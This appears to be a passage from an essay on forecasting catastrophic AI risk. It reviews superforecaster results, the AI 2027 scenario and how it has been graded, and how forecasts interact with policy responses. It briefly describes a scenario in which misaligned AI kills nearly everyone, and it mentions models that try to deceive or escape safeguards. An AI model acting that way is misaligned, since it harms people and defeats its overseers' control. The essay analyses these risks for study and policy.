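They also disagreed about speed. The worried group gave a median probability of about 40% to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave about 30%. The sceptics seem to have expected AI to change the world much more slowly, which would leave more time to respond. So their disagreement about timing may include some disagreement about how people would respond.

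By 2025 the institute could check the tournament's short-term forecasts. AI had improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. For example, an AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6%. But people who did better on the short-term questions did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of the risk of extinction, so the results don't show which group to believe about that risk.

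### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast whose authors say in a footnote that they hope to be wrong. In the story, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence, far beyond any human, by early 2028. The United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety. In one ending, misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, people keep control of AI, but a small group of technology owners and officials ends up with most of the power.

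Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, but his median was already 2028, meaning he thought it as likely as not to have happened by then. Other authors' medians were as late as the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author, therefore describes the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Eli Lifland, another co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, though every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly.

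The story is detailed enough to grade. In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared how far various measures had moved with its own story's predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the story had AI agents scoring 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. By August, the group put the pace at 70–90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

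The forecasters graded their own forecast more strictly on the coding test than an outsider did, even though they had a reason to be generous. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), the outsider's review, counts a score of 82% in late September as a near miss.

In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing more of the research. The uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the story, in which AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the story's timing is more accurate than it seemed in February.

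*AI 2027* also predicted how people would respond, and those predictions have a mixed record. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but its authors have seen no sign of this. The predictions about the US look closer. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had worked with the story's authors, points out that US officials in the story sideline people who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop some of its limits on military use, though a judge blocked the move. Neither result suggests that the warning has slowed AI down.

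### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts have changed a good deal. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists the years by which they thought advanced AI was as likely as not to exist.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
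| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast dates, and newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Guardian reported in a headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The project complained that several articles had made the change look larger by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. They did so because AI agents had impressed them and the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

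The forecasters changed their estimates because of test results, errors in their model and experience with new systems, not because a government had acted. None of these changes is therefore a sign that the forecast prevented what it predicted.

The effect of a response would have been hard to see in their dates anyway because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit, they had never been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for a government slowdown. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts did, but some of the forecasters were assuming the opposite. Since August 2026 they have forecast only what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically possible. FutureSearch's first forecast, by contrast, put the arrival of superhuman coders in 2032 partly because it expected governments to intervene, so its date was not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's. FutureSearch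 has since moved its date to 2031.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel, comes closer to giving one forecast for each response. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it. Without their action, it would have arrived in 2030. Readers still need to know how likely such a deal is. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of that likelihood, which he can do without changing either date.

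### Telling prevention from a mistake

An older forecast by Kokotajlo shows how hard it can be to explain why a predicted harm didn't happen. In a 2021 essay, he described the world up to 2026 and got much of it right, but he also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would drive Americans with different politics onto separate versions of the internet. He agrees in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) that this mostly didn't happen.

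Many people were warning about AI misinformation in 2021, so perhaps the warnings led someone to prevent it. Kokotajlo and Collier discuss other explanations: technology companies became less keen to push political views, and developers have found it hard to build a model with a strong political slant. Kokotajlo also thinks the propaganda could be as widespread as he predicted without anyone having noticed. If warnings had prevented it, there would probably be more propaganda where nobody heeded them, for example from bot farms running models without safeguards. Researchers could look for that, but it would be hard to find because bot farm operators don't publish their results.

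For *AI 2027*, it will help that the story describes steps before the disaster. Suppose that 2035 comes and there has been no catastrophe. The explanation depends on what happened along the way:

| What happened by 2035 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| AI never became that capable, though nobody held it back | The forecast was wrong about the technology |
| AI never became that capable, because governments held it back | The response postponed the danger, if there was one |
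| AI became that capable, and developers caught and fixed serious misalignment | The response prevented at least some harm |
| AI became that capable, nobody did much, and nothing went wrong | The danger was smaller than forecast, or people were lucky |

Because of luck, the absence of a catastrophe will be very weak evidence about how large the risk was. Suppose someone thinks the risk without a response is equally likely to be 30% or 3%. If nobody responds and no catastrophe happens, the chance that 30% was right falls only from 50% to about 42%, because a 30% risk usually passes without a catastrophe. If a strong response cut either risk by four fifths, the chance falls only to about 49%.

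Records of what developers found will be more useful. If companies kept examples of models that tried to deceive or escape, and noted which safeguard stopped each one, later researchers could estimate what would have happened without the safeguards. They could also look at what happened at companies that used fewer safeguards. Some of this evidence exists, but METR's October review relied on examples that the public can't see.

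### When trust weakens the response

The two forecasters above disagreed about whether people would respond, but both treated the chance of a response as fixed. It may depend on which forecast people believe. Suppose a strong response is 80% likely if people are alarmed by a forecast of 25.2%, but only 20% likely if they are reassured by a forecast of 10.8%. Then the true risk is 10.8% if everyone believes the higher forecast and 25.2% if everyone believes the lower one, so each forecast would be right if people believed the other.

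If the chance of a response rises steadily between those two points, the accurate forecast is 18%, which gives a strong response a 50% chance. A forecaster who started at 25.2% and kept correcting the last published number would never reach 18%, as in the earlier example with a steep response.

The real response to AI depends much less than that on any one number. But something similar can happen when people relax because they think someone else is dealing with the problem. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the September accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology. If it does, voters may put less pressure on Congress to pass a law. Without one, the accord would remain voluntary, and a company could drop promises it found too expensive. So far there is little sign that people are relaxing. In the October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

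The loop makes it dangerous for people to do less about a risk because a forecast assumes they will deal with it. Suppose a senator votes against one of the federal bills after hearing that the risk is only 10.8%. The forecaster reached that number by assuming that senators would probably vote for bills like it. It would be more useful to tell the senator that the risk is 30% without a strong response and 6% with one.
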